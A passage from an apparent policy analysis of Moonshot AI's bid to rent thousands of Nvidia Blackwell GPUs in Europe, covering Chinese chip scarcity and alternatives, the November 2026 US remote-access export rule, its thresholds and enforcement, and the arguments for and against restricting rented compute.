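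The US benchmark is uncertain too. Thunder Compute, a GPU rental company, lists US on-demand prices for a B300 in October 2026 from $7.10 to $17.80 an hour, with Nebius at $9.50. On-demand customers pay more than customers who sign for years because they can leave at any time. SemiAnalysis' price is closer to what a large tenant would expect, but it dates from August. If long contracts had risen to $5 an hour by November, a three-year lease in Qingyang would cost about twice the US rate instead of nearly four times.

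So the premium was probably somewhere between two and four times the price of a long US contract.

### Scarcity in China and the appeal of Europe

Server sale prices are clearer evidence of scarcity than rental prices, because there is no rental term to guess. In late 2025 a B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China and $500,000 in the US, making it roughly 15% more expensive in China. By April 2026 the price had risen to about 7 million yuan in China but only $550,000 in the US, so Chinese buyers were paying about 80% more.

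Reuters' sources attributed the increase to strong demand and to a crackdown on smuggling, especially the March prosecution of Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw. Alibaba's Qwen, MiniMax and Zhipu each reported that usage had risen as much as six- or sevenfold since December. But buyers in the US also wanted more GPUs, and prices there rose by only a tenth, so restricted supply seems to explain most of the gap.

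The shortage probably got worse. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives a black-market price of $2.8 million for a B300 "rack" in November. If "rack" means one eight-GPU server, the price had nearly tripled since April. But a rack can hold several servers, in which case the price per server rose less or not at all.

Scarcity may not explain the whole premium in Qingyang. At least two companies handled the servers before Moonshot could use them, and each presumably took a profit. Lingmeixin also had to pay interest and accept the risk of US penalties. Despite the shortage, chips still reached China, and SemiAnalysis estimates that smugglers have brought in hundreds of thousands.

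A legal rental in Europe would have avoided most of these costs. At $2.52 per GPU per hour, $64.8 million would rent about 980 B300s for three years or 590 for five, compared with 256 in Qingyang. 8,000 GPUs would cost about $2 billion at the Qingyang price and about $530 million for three years in Europe.

Europe also offered scale. Moonshot would have needed 31 deals like the one in Qingyang to get 8,000 GPUs, and GPUs from separate deals could easily have ended up in different data centers with no fast network between them. Moonshot recommends 64 GPUs per copy of K3, so the 256 GPUs in Qingyang could run only four copies. Repeating K3's main training run on them would take more than two and a half years.

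Legally supplied chips are also easier to repair or replace. Nvidia warned in April that "unlawful diversion is a recipe for failure" for large systems because it does not service diverted ones. If each GPU failed once every five years, Lingmeixin would have about one failure a week and no help from the manufacturer. A European neocloud could ask Nvidia or the server maker for a replacement.

With the Hong Kong listing planned for early 2027, a contract with a European neocloud would also have been much easier to explain to investors than servers of unknown origin.

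### Could Moonshot use Chinese chips instead?

By mid-2026, other Chinese developers had shown that they could train large models without Nvidia. Meituan, one of Moonshot's investors, trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on Chinese hardware. Fortune (2026) quotes the analyst Paul Triolo as saying this would have been "inconceivable" in October 2022, when the US controls began. Meituan's model is a little over half the size of K3, although total size is a poor guide to how much computation training took.

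Z.ai, the Beijing developer formerly called Zhipu, has gone further, building a one-gigawatt site entirely with Chinese chips and switching on part of it, according to James (2026) in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*. It also runs several clusters of 10,000 Chinese chips. But the number of chips overstates their computing power. A Huawei 910B, a widely used Chinese AI chip, is rated at around 350 trillion 16-bit operations per second, less than a sixth of a B200's rate. Moonshot would need more than 50,000 910Bs to match 8,000 B200s, though it would need fewer chips if it could get Huawei's newer models.

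Rents suggest that customers see an even bigger difference. SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* (2026) gives a July rent of 13,500 to 22,000 yuan a month for a server with eight 910Bs. In April a B300 server rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month, about 9 to 14 times as much, for roughly six times the 16-bit arithmetic. Some of the difference reflects the scarcity of Nvidia chips. Customers may also be paying for Nvidia's software, which most developers already use, and for features that the older Huawei chip lacks.

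A B300 can do arithmetic directly on K3's 4-bit parameters, at up to 14,000 trillion operations per second. The 910B can't, so it would have to convert the parameters to a larger format first. It also has only 64 gigabytes of memory, compared with the B300's 288. Four 910B servers would have barely enough memory for one copy of K3, and together they would rent for about 54,000 yuan a month at SMM's lowest price. That is less than a third of the rent for one B300 server, but they would serve far fewer users.

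Chinese chips could therefore take over some of Moonshot's inference, particularly jobs that don't need a quick reply. Training K4 on them looks possible but difficult. Moonshot would have to find several times as many chips and adapt its training software to them, which would delay K4 while the company was trying to keep up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Z.ai had a stronger reason to accept such a delay because the US had already blacklisted it.

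China's market was moving in the same direction, though Nvidia still led it with 55% according to the April Reuters report. AMD had 4%, and presumably most of the remaining two-fifths or so belonged to Chinese chipmakers. Moonshot may well have been among their customers. But a week after the news about Z.ai's data center, Chen reported that Moonshot wanted more Blackwells for K4, and it was still asking for them in Europe in November.

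## The US rule on remote access

Since 19 November 2026, the US has required a license to rent more than a few hundred Blackwell GPUs to a Chinese company from a data center outside the US. Moonshot's European request was for at least 24 times the limit.

### Earlier attempts to cover rentals

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have rationed chips by country. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule sorted countries into three tiers, with China and the other arms-embargoed countries at the bottom. Each country in the middle tier had a quota of 790 million TPP, equal to about 50,000 high-end GPUs of the time or 22,000 B200s. Britain and Norway were in the top tier, which had no quota, but Portugal was in the middle one. A quota would have left operators with fewer GPUs to rent out, but it alone would not have stopped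 them from renting to Chinese customers.

The rule came closer to regulating rentals by adding a control on model weights, or parameters. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* applied this control to the most advanced closed-weight models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese company that trained such a model on rented GPUs abroad could have needed a license to bring its weights to China. Kimi K3 would have been exempt because anyone can download it and its training probably took only a fifth of the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, describes the rule's steps toward restricting cloud access as limited. The Trump administration suspended the rule before it took effect.

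Congress tried to give BIS explicit power over rentals. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. On 12 January 2026 the House passed a revised version, which would let BIS control foreigners' use of restricted items through the internet or a cloud service, according to Latham & Watkins. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republicans and two Democrats as backers of the Senate version.

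Supporters of the bill thought BIS needed it. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that existing controls "do not clearly reach" computing power customers rent through the cloud. It also warns that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The Carnegie Endowment reported in May that industry groups and foreign governments were wary of giving the US such broad authority over an international service.

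BIS was meanwhile investigating Chinese companies' access to advanced US chips under its existing powers. Citing two people familiar with the process, The Information then reported in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* that the Commerce Department was completing a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using such chips in other countries.

### Who wrote the rule

BIS published the text on 16 November. It said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. This is very unusual. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Treasury's role also matters for Moonshot because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened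 Chinese AI companies with sanctions in July.

The rule came out the week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls it the first policy response to the controversy around Huang.

It is an interim final rule, which means that it took effect at once and BIS is accepting public comments afterwards.

### What section 744.24 requires

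The central provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that a company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they are destined for a data center that will give a company from China or another listed country access to a "significant volume" of computing power. The rule also applies to servers that contain these chips and to related software and technology.

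Whoever supplies or transfers the chips must get the license. Depending on the transaction, that could be Nvidia, a server maker, a reseller or the data center operator. Moonshot would not normally apply for it, but would presumably have to tell the operator what it planned to do with the GPUs.

The test applies to the data center as a whole. If an operator has 20,000 GPUs at a site and rents 1,000 B200s there to Moonshot, the rule, read literally, would require a license for every later shipment of advanced chips to that site, even chips meant for a German carmaker. This helps explain why companies that sell Nvidia chips reportedly told neoclouds they would supply no GPUs if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies.

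As elsewhere in export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and willful ignorance is no excuse. The rule also requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. A neocloud that deliberately doesn't ask who owns its customer would therefore have a poor defense.

This is still more forgiving than the strict liability for selling Blackwell chips to a Chinese-owned buyer. Under section 744.24, a seller that checks its customer properly but is deceived should not be liable.

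The rule applies the same headquarters test to customers as the restriction on sales does. The test also covers a customer's ultimate parent company, so Moonshot could not avoid the rule by signing through a Dutch subsidiary. Perkins Coie's January 2025 list of Country Group D:5 had 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Morrison Foerster notes that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose.

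The rule also covers indirect access, so using an intermediary would not help Moonshot avoid it. If a Japanese company leased GPUs in Europe and passed the capacity on to Moonshot, the operator would need a license as soon as it knew of the arrangement.

The rule is less clear when another company runs Moonshot's models. It covers computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company. A European cloud company that downloads K3 and offers it to its own customers is providing the computing power to them, so it probably needs no license. But Moonshot has sought a share of the revenue from cloud companies that host K3. If a cloud company abroad made such a deal, BIS could argue that it was running the GPUs partly "for" Moonshot.

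The limit for what counts as significant is 12 million TPP in total, at one data center or across several linked ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Digital links count, so the buildings can be far apart.

The descriptions of the rule leave some doubt about whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them together, because BIS refers in some places to "an entity" and in others to "companies". A data center could rent 300 B200s to Moonshot and another 300 to Tencent without a license only if each customer has its own limit. An operator would be unwise to rely on that reading until BIS clarifies the point.

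If a data center starts providing a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies, even long after its chips arrive, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company that now holds the chips took no part in the original sale. Otherwise, an operator could buy GPUs for a European customer and rent them to Moonshot a month later without a license.

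The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, from the license requirement. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could help ByteDance if it uses rented GPUs to select videos for TikTok, but not if it uses them for a chatbot. Kimi answers questions and writes code, so Moonshot could not use the exemption for its main business.

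BIS will review applications case by case. This is more lenient than its policy on selling chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, where it kept a presumption of denial in January 2026. For example, BIS would presume denial if a company applied to sell 8,000 B300s to a Moonshot subsidiary in the Netherlands, but not if a Dutch neocloud applied to rent the same GPUs to that subsidiary, although the subsidiary would get much the same use out of them. One possible reason for the difference is that the operator keeps control of rented GPUs and can cut off the customer.

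**Existing services.** A data center that was already providing a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies before the rule was published has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Operators that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which presumably means they could have trouble buying more US chips.

### How many GPUs exceed the limit

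A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operand, using the number format that gives the highest result. A data center's total is the sum for all the relevant chips.

For a B200, the main formats give the same answer, because halving the number of bits doubles the speed:

- 16-bit: 2,250 × 16 = 36,000
- 8-bit: 4,500 × 8 = 36,000
- 4-bit: 9,000 × 4 = 36,000

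Nvidia made the B300 much faster than the B200 at 4-bit arithmetic but left its 16-bit speed about the same. The B300 can perform 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 14,000 × 4 = 56,000. The limit therefore allows only about two-thirds as many B300s as B200s.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips without a license | TPP of 8,000 chips | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
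| H200 | about 15,800 | 759 | 126 million | 11 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 333 | 288 million | 24 |
| B300 | about 56,000 | 214 | 448 million | 37 |
| GB300, per GPU | about 60,000 | 200 | 480 million | 40 |

The figures for the B300 and GB300 are less certain because Nvidia's published 4-bit speeds for these chips range from about 13,500 to 15,000 trillion operations per second, depending on the system. At those speeds, the limit is between 200 and 222 GPUs. Only two full GB300 racks, each with 72 GPUs, would fit under that limit.

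The uncertainty doesn't affect Moonshot's request. Even if all 8,000 GPUs had been B200s, the slowest Blackwell chips in the table, the operator would have needed a license for all but the first 4% of the order.

Moonshot could do some useful work below the limit. With 214 B300s, it could run three copies of K3 on 64 GPUs each. Scaling down the earlier estimate of 450,000 coding sessions a day on 8,000 GPUs gives about 12,000 a day. Renting the 214 GPUs would cost a little under $5 million a year at the neocloud price of $2.52 per GPU-hour. But repeating K3's main training run on 333 B200s would take about two years.

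BIS says it set the rule's limit at a level of computing power that companies can use for "training or running of advanced SI models". (US government documents now use SI, for "super intelligence", instead of AI.) The estimates for K3 suggest that the limit seriously hinders training but still permits small-scale inference.

### Applying the rule to Moonshot's request

The consequences for a European operator depend on whether it already had the GPUs when the rule took effect.

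| GPUs on 19 November | Event that requires a license | Likely applicant | When the license is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet delivered | Shipment to a data center that will serve Moonshot | Seller or exporter | Before shipment |
| Installed, with no large Chinese customer | Change of use to serve Moonshot | Operator | Before Moonshot gets access |
| Installed and already serving Moonshot above the limit | Continued service | Operator | By 17 February 2027 |

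Moonshot's talks probably fall into the first or second row. The 90-day period is for data centers that were already "providing" computing power. CNBC reported early in November that Moonshot was still in talks, so the operator could use the period only if it had signed a contract and started the service within about two weeks.

Moonshot's plan to use the GPUs mainly for inference would not exempt the operator either. BIS's summary of the rule emphasizes training, but its explanation refers to both training and running advanced models. In a case-by-case review, the operator could argue that answering ordinary users' questions is less dangerous than training K4. It might offer to restrict what Moonshot runs or let BIS inspect usage records. But Moonshot could easily switch a well-connected cluster to training, so BIS would have to trust the operator's monitoring.

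Even without a formal presumption of denial, approval looks unlikely given the BIS investigation and the White House's accusations against Moonshot. Moonshot may have judged its chances similarly when it dropped its Indonesian deal.

### Could Moonshot split the order?

Moonshot could try to stay under the limit by renting from many data centers. It would need at least 25 unlinked sites for 8,000 B200s, or 38 for the same number of B300s. If each copy of K3 used 64 GPUs, Moonshot could run five copies on 320 B200s at each of 25 sites, or 125 in all, as many as on a single cluster of 8,000. The arrangement would work for inference but be close to useless for training K4.

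The provision on linked data centers would make this hard to do legally. A company with users worldwide normally sends each request to whichever site has room, and BIS's description of linked data centers includes sites networked to balance workloads in this way. If one neocloud owned all 25 sites and managed them together, they would almost certainly count as one data center.

The harder case is 25 operators connected only by their shared customer, Moonshot, whose own software would divide requests among them. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether the rule would count them together, and whether to keep computing power for Chinese customers separate. It also identifies the limit and the method of adding up sites as key subjects for public comments. Finding 25 willing suppliers would be hard, and Moonshot would have to persuade each of them that a small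 contract was worth the risk of losing access to Nvidia chips.

### How a US rule binds a European operator

The US regulates the chips wherever they go. Nvidia designs its GPUs in California but has most of them made in Taiwan. Under the "foreign direct product rule", a chip made abroad is subject to US export regulations if its production depended on certain American technology or software. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule keeps this provision's worldwide scope for advanced chips. A Blackwell GPU made in Taiwan and installed in Portugal can therefore remain under US rules even if it has never been in the United States.

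European companies also can't avoid the rule by building the GPU into their own equipment. US regulations normally ignore a small share of American content in a foreign product. Morrison Foerster explains that this exception doesn't apply here, so the rule applies equally to servers assembled in Europe if they contain the covered chips.

For chips already installed, the legal argument depends on the term "in-country transfer", which covers a change of use or user even if the GPU stays in the same rack. When an operator starts renting the GPU to Moonshot above the limit, BIS regards the new use as a transfer, and the operator needs a license.

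BIS could issue the rule without waiting for Congress because section 744.24 regulates the movement and use of the chips that make remote access possible, while the Remote Access Security Act would regulate access itself. For a large rental in Europe, the result is similar. But the argument for using section 744.24 is weaker for installed chips than for new shipments. A neocloud could object that its GPUs were used to rent out computing power both before and after Moonshot arrived, so their end use had not changed.

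The same approach seems to leave a gap inside the United States. Renting out a GPU in Virginia doesn't export the chip, and it isn't an "in-country transfer" either, because that term refers to transfers within a foreign country. BIS describes its target as computing power in foreign data centers. The bill in Congress could cover domestic rentals too. The gap may not help Moonshot much, since American cloud companies have their own reasons to avoid a customer that the White House has publicly accused.

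Under US law, a European operator's willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million each, and civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction. Collecting a penalty in Europe could be slow, but BIS can act faster by stopping American suppliers from dealing with the company. This could do more damage than a fine, because a neocloud has to keep buying GPUs to grow and needs Nvidia's software and support for the ones it has.

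European law offers Moonshot little protection from the US rule. The EU has a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign measures, but it covers specific US sanctions, mainly against Cuba and Iran, and not the US export regulations on chips. An operator in the EU is therefore free to refuse Moonshot because of the US rule, and most would probably do so.

The new rule does simplify some sales to Europe. It formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, so European operators without a Chinese parent or large Chinese customers no longer have to rely on BIS's promise not to enforce the requirement.

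It also removes the control on model weights. If BIS approved a European cluster and Moonshot trained K4 there, that control would not stop the company from downloading the finished weights to Beijing. BIS would have to consider this when deciding whether to license the rental, or add a condition to the license.

### The dispute over past rentals

The rule also affects deals that operators made before November 2026, because of assertions about the legal status of those deals that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. If some of them already needed licenses, the suppliers and operators could face penalties for rentals they thought were legal.

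BIS will probably rely on the word "for" in its argument. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which already covered chips "for" a company with a Chinese parent. This argument would apply most strongly to GPUs that a neocloud ordered to fill a Chinese contract, as Nscale did for ByteDance in Norway.

BIS's own 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing are among the good reasons to doubt this interpretation. Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, says that the new rule "materially narrows" the position in those opinions without entirely overturning it, so rentals below the limit remain outside the license requirement.

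BIS's wording supports the lawyers to some extent. BIS describes the rule as "establishing new restrictions" on data centers that supply Chinese companies remotely, and an agency would not normally need new restrictions for something that was already illegal without a license. The long effort to pass the Remote Access Security Act also lends them some support.

The 90-day period doesn't necessarily mean BIS accepts that earlier rentals were legal. Letting operators continue while they apply can be a practical decision, and BIS has shown similar leniency where it thought a sale had needed a license. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* describes how the agency's May 2026 guidance on sales to Chinese-owned buyers let genuine data center operators keep using the chips they had.

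The lawyers seem to have the stronger case on ordinary rentals, in which an operator bought GPUs for its general business and later found a Chinese customer. BIS has a better argument when a supplier knew the chips were going into a cluster built for one Chinese company. Even then, an operator could argue that it relied on the agency's published opinions and had no fair warning of a different interpretation.

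The question could remain open for years. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency in court, so a judge might consider the question only after BIS tried to penalize someone. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty. A rental that began in mid-2025 could therefore cause legal trouble until 2030, which would worry a lender or anyone buying shares in the operator.

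### Countries that need a license for every customer

The rule separately requires a license for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the five countries that BIS named as diversion risks. The requirement applies even if the buyer has no Chinese owners or customers. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan.

No European country is on the list, but the Commerce Secretary can add one after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule can also affect European neoclouds through their projects in Asia. Nscale is British, so it does not qualify for the American exemption and would need a license to bring GPUs to its planned Indonesian site for Tencent.

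The new restriction on rentals applies to data centers anywhere that serve companies from arms-embargoed nations, which is why it matters in Europe. Some early coverage confused the two parts of the rule. For example, the summary of *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) refers to data centers "in arms-embargoed nations".

BIS also threatens to penalize countries that tolerate evasion. Penalties could include restrictions on their exports to the United States, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. BIS could also add the companies and individuals involved to the Entity List or temporarily cut off their access to US exports.

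The threat to restrict imports is the most striking because it would punish a country's other industries for what its data centers did. European countries' export laws mostly don't cover renting out a GPU, so a government might have no legal way to stop an operator that was evading the American rule, and US officials could see its inaction as tolerance. But an EU country would be a difficult target, since the EU conducts trade policy for all its members and could respond as a bloc.

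The rule also limits how chip designers in countries subject to a license requirement can get advanced processors made abroad. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced designs are restricted data center chips, and they now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption. This could make it harder for Chinese companies to replace rented Nvidia GPUs with chips of their own design.

### Comments, licenses and enforcement

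The public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS could then change the limit, the treatment of linked sites or any other part of the rule, but the current version applies in the meantime. Operators with existing Chinese customers must have their licenses, not just apply for them, by 17 February, four weeks after comments close. Waiting to see whether BIS raises the limit would therefore be a considerable risk.

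BIS's decision on Nscale's application to keep renting GPUs to ByteDance could show how it treats a European data center with a large Chinese customer. Moonshot could infer little about its own chances from an approval, though, because ByteDance could claim the recommender exemption for some of its work and did not face the same accusations of copying Anthropic's model.

Enforcement will differ between existing and new rentals. As of early December, an operator already serving a Chinese company still had more than two months to get a license. A European operator that first gave Moonshot access to 8,000 Blackwell GPUs after 19 November would have needed a license from the first day.

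## The dispute over restricting rented chips

Supporters of the remote access rule argue that Moonshot could do the same work on a GPU in Europe as on one in Beijing, so a ban on sales alone achieved little. Opponents reply that a rented chip stays under someone else's control, and that turning Chinese customers away costs US and allied companies money and pushes China toward its own chips.

### The case for restriction

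Michael Lawler, the Republican congressman who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, told Congress that renting chips gave China "a real tool to sidestep" US export restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, praised the new rule for similar reasons in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The Washington think tank CNAS had pointed out the gap before Moonshot's models existed, in *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023).

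They are right on the technical point. A cluster trains K4 equally fast whether Moonshot owns or rents it, and the distance to Europe adds little delay. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Tan (2026) mentions exceptions such as autonomous weapons, which need chips on site. But he considers rented chips more than sufficient for training leading models or analyzing intelligence.

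The appeal to consistency is weaker than it was, because the US now licenses some sales. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis from May 2026, puts the reported limit on H200 licenses at 75,000 chips per customer. A Chinese company that bought that many could own, in China, about four times as much 16-bit computing power as the 8,000 Blackwells Moonshot wanted to rent in Europe. The Institute for Security and Technology saw the decision to license H200s as a sign that the government was willing to replace strict exclusion with "managed access". Supporters of restriction can answer that this decision was itself the mistake, and that few of the chips had reached China by August.

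Anthropic has a more urgent argument. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, describes Anthropic as one of the main advocates of tight controls. Anthropic thinks AI models may soon be able to build their own successors without human help, which could give whoever gets there first a decisive lead. It also wants developers to slow down for safety, which would be too risky for the US unless China slowed down too. On this view, waiting a year to restrict rentals could be too late. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the best-known critic of this view, treats AI that improves AI as another step in normal development. Both companies have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Moonshot and Nvidia sells the chips.

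### How much scarcity has held Chinese labs back

Restricting rentals makes sense only if Chinese developers need the computing power. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* projects that in 2026 China will own less than 5% as much computing power as the US. The amount Chinese developers rent is unknown, but one estimate, from the Institute for Progress, is 1.05 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026. Moonshot's European cluster would have added less than 2% to that.

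Rhodium Group counts all the computing power available to Chinese companies and expects the US to have about six times as much in 2027, or twelve times if it strictly enforces its controls. A sixth is far more than 5%, which suggests that renting and smuggling add a lot of computing power, although the two estimates cover different years and use different methods. The twelvefold figure also depends on the US stopping smuggling and withdrawing H200 licenses, so restricting rentals would produce only part of the change.

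The best-known argument that scarcity matters less than this is based on DeepSeek's success. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, from early 2025, describes how DeepSeek built a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the computing cost, which encouraged people who thought efficient methods had undermined chip controls. If a developer can get the same result with fewer chips, denying it chips should hurt less.

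Greater efficiency does not seem to have reduced Moonshot's demand for chips. The company says K3 used computing power about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but K3's main training run probably took around six times as many operations as K2's did a year earlier. Moonshot used its efficiency gains to build a better model and still wanted more chips. American developers can use efficient methods too, and they have more chips.

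Results from Chinese labs are harder to interpret. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro overtook GPT-6 Astra on one index, which suggests that US controls had not crippled the company. But Moonshot reportedly trained K3 on Nvidia chips, so its success doesn't show that it could have managed without them. The chip shortage has more clearly limited how many people Moonshot could serve, since it had to pause new subscriptions. Tencent also expected the tighter rules to disrupt its next model, but only in the short term. This evidence suggests that the controls cause delays and lost customers more than they create a lasting barrier.

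Tan reports the argument that individual rentals are too small to matter. He writes that the 2,300 Blackwells INF Tech used in Indonesia were enough to adapt a leading model but "orders of magnitude fewer" than it would need to train a new one. That seems too strong, because by the earlier estimate about 2,700 B200s could complete K3's main training run in three months.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, treats export controls as half of a strategy that also involves building more computing power in the US and allied countries. Because that strategy aims to widen the gap with China, a good Chinese model doesn't prove that the controls failed. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) is skeptical of the broader American belief that the US can "lock in" its lead, and of the assumption that other governments will readily give up sovereignty for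 access to US technology. European governments could likewise object on sovereignty grounds to a US rule about data centers on their territory.

### Keeping chips where someone can switch them off

An operator can cut off a customer in minutes, but nobody in the US can switch off the B300s that Moonshot reportedly rented in Qingyang. Tan also argues that allowing rentals could help US intelligence. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, but they have the technical ability to do so, and US surveillance law lets the government collect information about foreigners from American providers.

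This is a better argument for letting Moonshot rent from Microsoft than from a European neocloud, over which US agencies have less legal reach. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centers in other countries for that reason.

Cutting off a customer also can't undo work it has already finished. K3's released files take up 1.56 terabytes, which Moonshot could download in about 20 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If Moonshot had trained K4 in Europe and copied the parameters to Beijing, the data center operator could have stopped only the next project.

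In an article written six months before the rule, Tan warned that if the US blocked rentals early, it would gain little and could not threaten to do so again when Chinese AI became more dangerous. The rule's case-by-case licensing weakens that objection because BIS can approve some rentals, attach conditions and tighten its policy later, so it still has something to bargain with. But a Chinese developer that has already lost one cluster will be reluctant to depend on another that needs US approval.

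### Revenue and Chinese chips

Nvidia argues that Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies should build on American technology. "America cannot win the AI race unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide," it told AFP, as Stan reports. A developer that writes its software for Nvidia GPUs has a reason to keep using them, and its spending helps fund the next generation. Supporters of controls reply that Moonshot can use those GPUs to take customers from American AI companies, which may cost the US more than Nvidia earns.

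Foreign cloud companies expected to lose money even before the rule. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, quotes the reaction to Nvidia's reported cap on Chinese business: "It will definitely hurt business". By early December, the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At $2.52 an hour, that amount would rent about 190,000 B300s for three years.

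Much of this business may go to other customers. Stan reports that thousands of B300s went up for sale after the rule, many of them originally meant for data centers with Chinese customers, and that Asian operators were looking for American tenants. It is too early to tell how many of the chips will find new users, but B300 rents had fallen only about 7% in a month, which doesn't suggest a collapse in demand.

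The effect on Chinese chipmakers could matter more in the long run. Rhodium Group estimated the ratio of US computing power to that of Chinese companies under two policies, one that lets Chinese companies rent through large American cloud companies and one that strictly enforces controls on rentals, smuggling and H200 sales.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
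|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If China's chip production grows at the same rate under either policy, strict enforcement leaves the US further ahead. That advantage disappears by 2030 only if enforcement makes that production grow quickly instead of slowly, in which case the US lead is five times under both policies.

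That seems unlikely, because China was already trying hard to replace American chips while rentals were legal. Beijing banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers in 2025, and Z.ai built its one-gigawatt site with Chinese chips before the rental rule. Rhodium Group also expects Beijing to keep replacing American chips regardless of US policy. The rental rule probably makes more difference to private companies like Moonshot, which kept choosing Nvidia when they could. If they switched to Huawei, their orders and engineers would help it improve its chips and software.

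Operators outside China might also switch to Chinese chips to avoid checking their customers. Tan takes this risk seriously in Southeast Asia but notes that Chinese suppliers have few AI chips to export for now.

### Beijing's objections

China's Ministry of Commerce objects that the US is interfering in trade between Chinese companies and companies in other countries. The ministry threatens countermeasures if the US persists, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to 蔺's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion': Chinese foreign ministry* (2026).

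The complaint about jurisdiction has some merit in the European case, because a Dutch operator and a Beijing customer could agree on a rental that breaks no Dutch law and still need US permission. The US answers that the operator accepted American export rules when it bought American chips. China's own ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centers makes its appeal to open trade less convincing, though that ban applies only inside China.

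The threat to retaliate deserves more attention than the legal complaint. Tan recalls that when the US extended its controls to Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted rare earth exports, partly in response to US tariffs as well. The two governments then agreed on a one-year truce. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need. As of 26 November, Stan described countermeasures against the new rule only as a threat.

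### Should inference count?

BIS's stated reasons for the rule apply to inference as well as training. BIS lists cyber-espionage, disinformation and weapons development among the dangers, and a military or intelligence agency would do all of these by running a finished model. At 50 output tokens per second each, 8,000 B300s could keep about 3,000 AI agents writing code around the clock. The operator could not easily tell whether those agents were fixing a shop's website or looking for weaknesses in a power company's network.

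Inference also produces training data. A developer can have a model solve problems, keep the good answers and train the next model on them. If tuned for volume, the European cluster could have generated as many tokens as Moonshot used to train K2 (15.5 trillion) in about 80 days. Much of that text would be useless for training, but inference could still contribute a large amount of data.

Tan would focus on training. He suggests checking customers more closely once they exceed a certain amount of computing power, and having BIS review license applications only for clusters large enough to train a leading model. The argument for restricting inference less is that most of it is ordinary commerce. A German programmer who uses Kimi to fix a bug, for example, does little to help China's armed forces. When a lease ends, Moonshot also keeps any model it trained on the chips but loses the capacity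 for inference.

But exempting inference would have undone much of the rule. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs may train in China and run inference abroad. That would free GPUs at Moonshot for K4, so the US would have to count both training and inference to limit the company's total computing power. If the US mainly fears particular uses, conditional licenses would do less damage to ordinary customers.

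### What an operator can see

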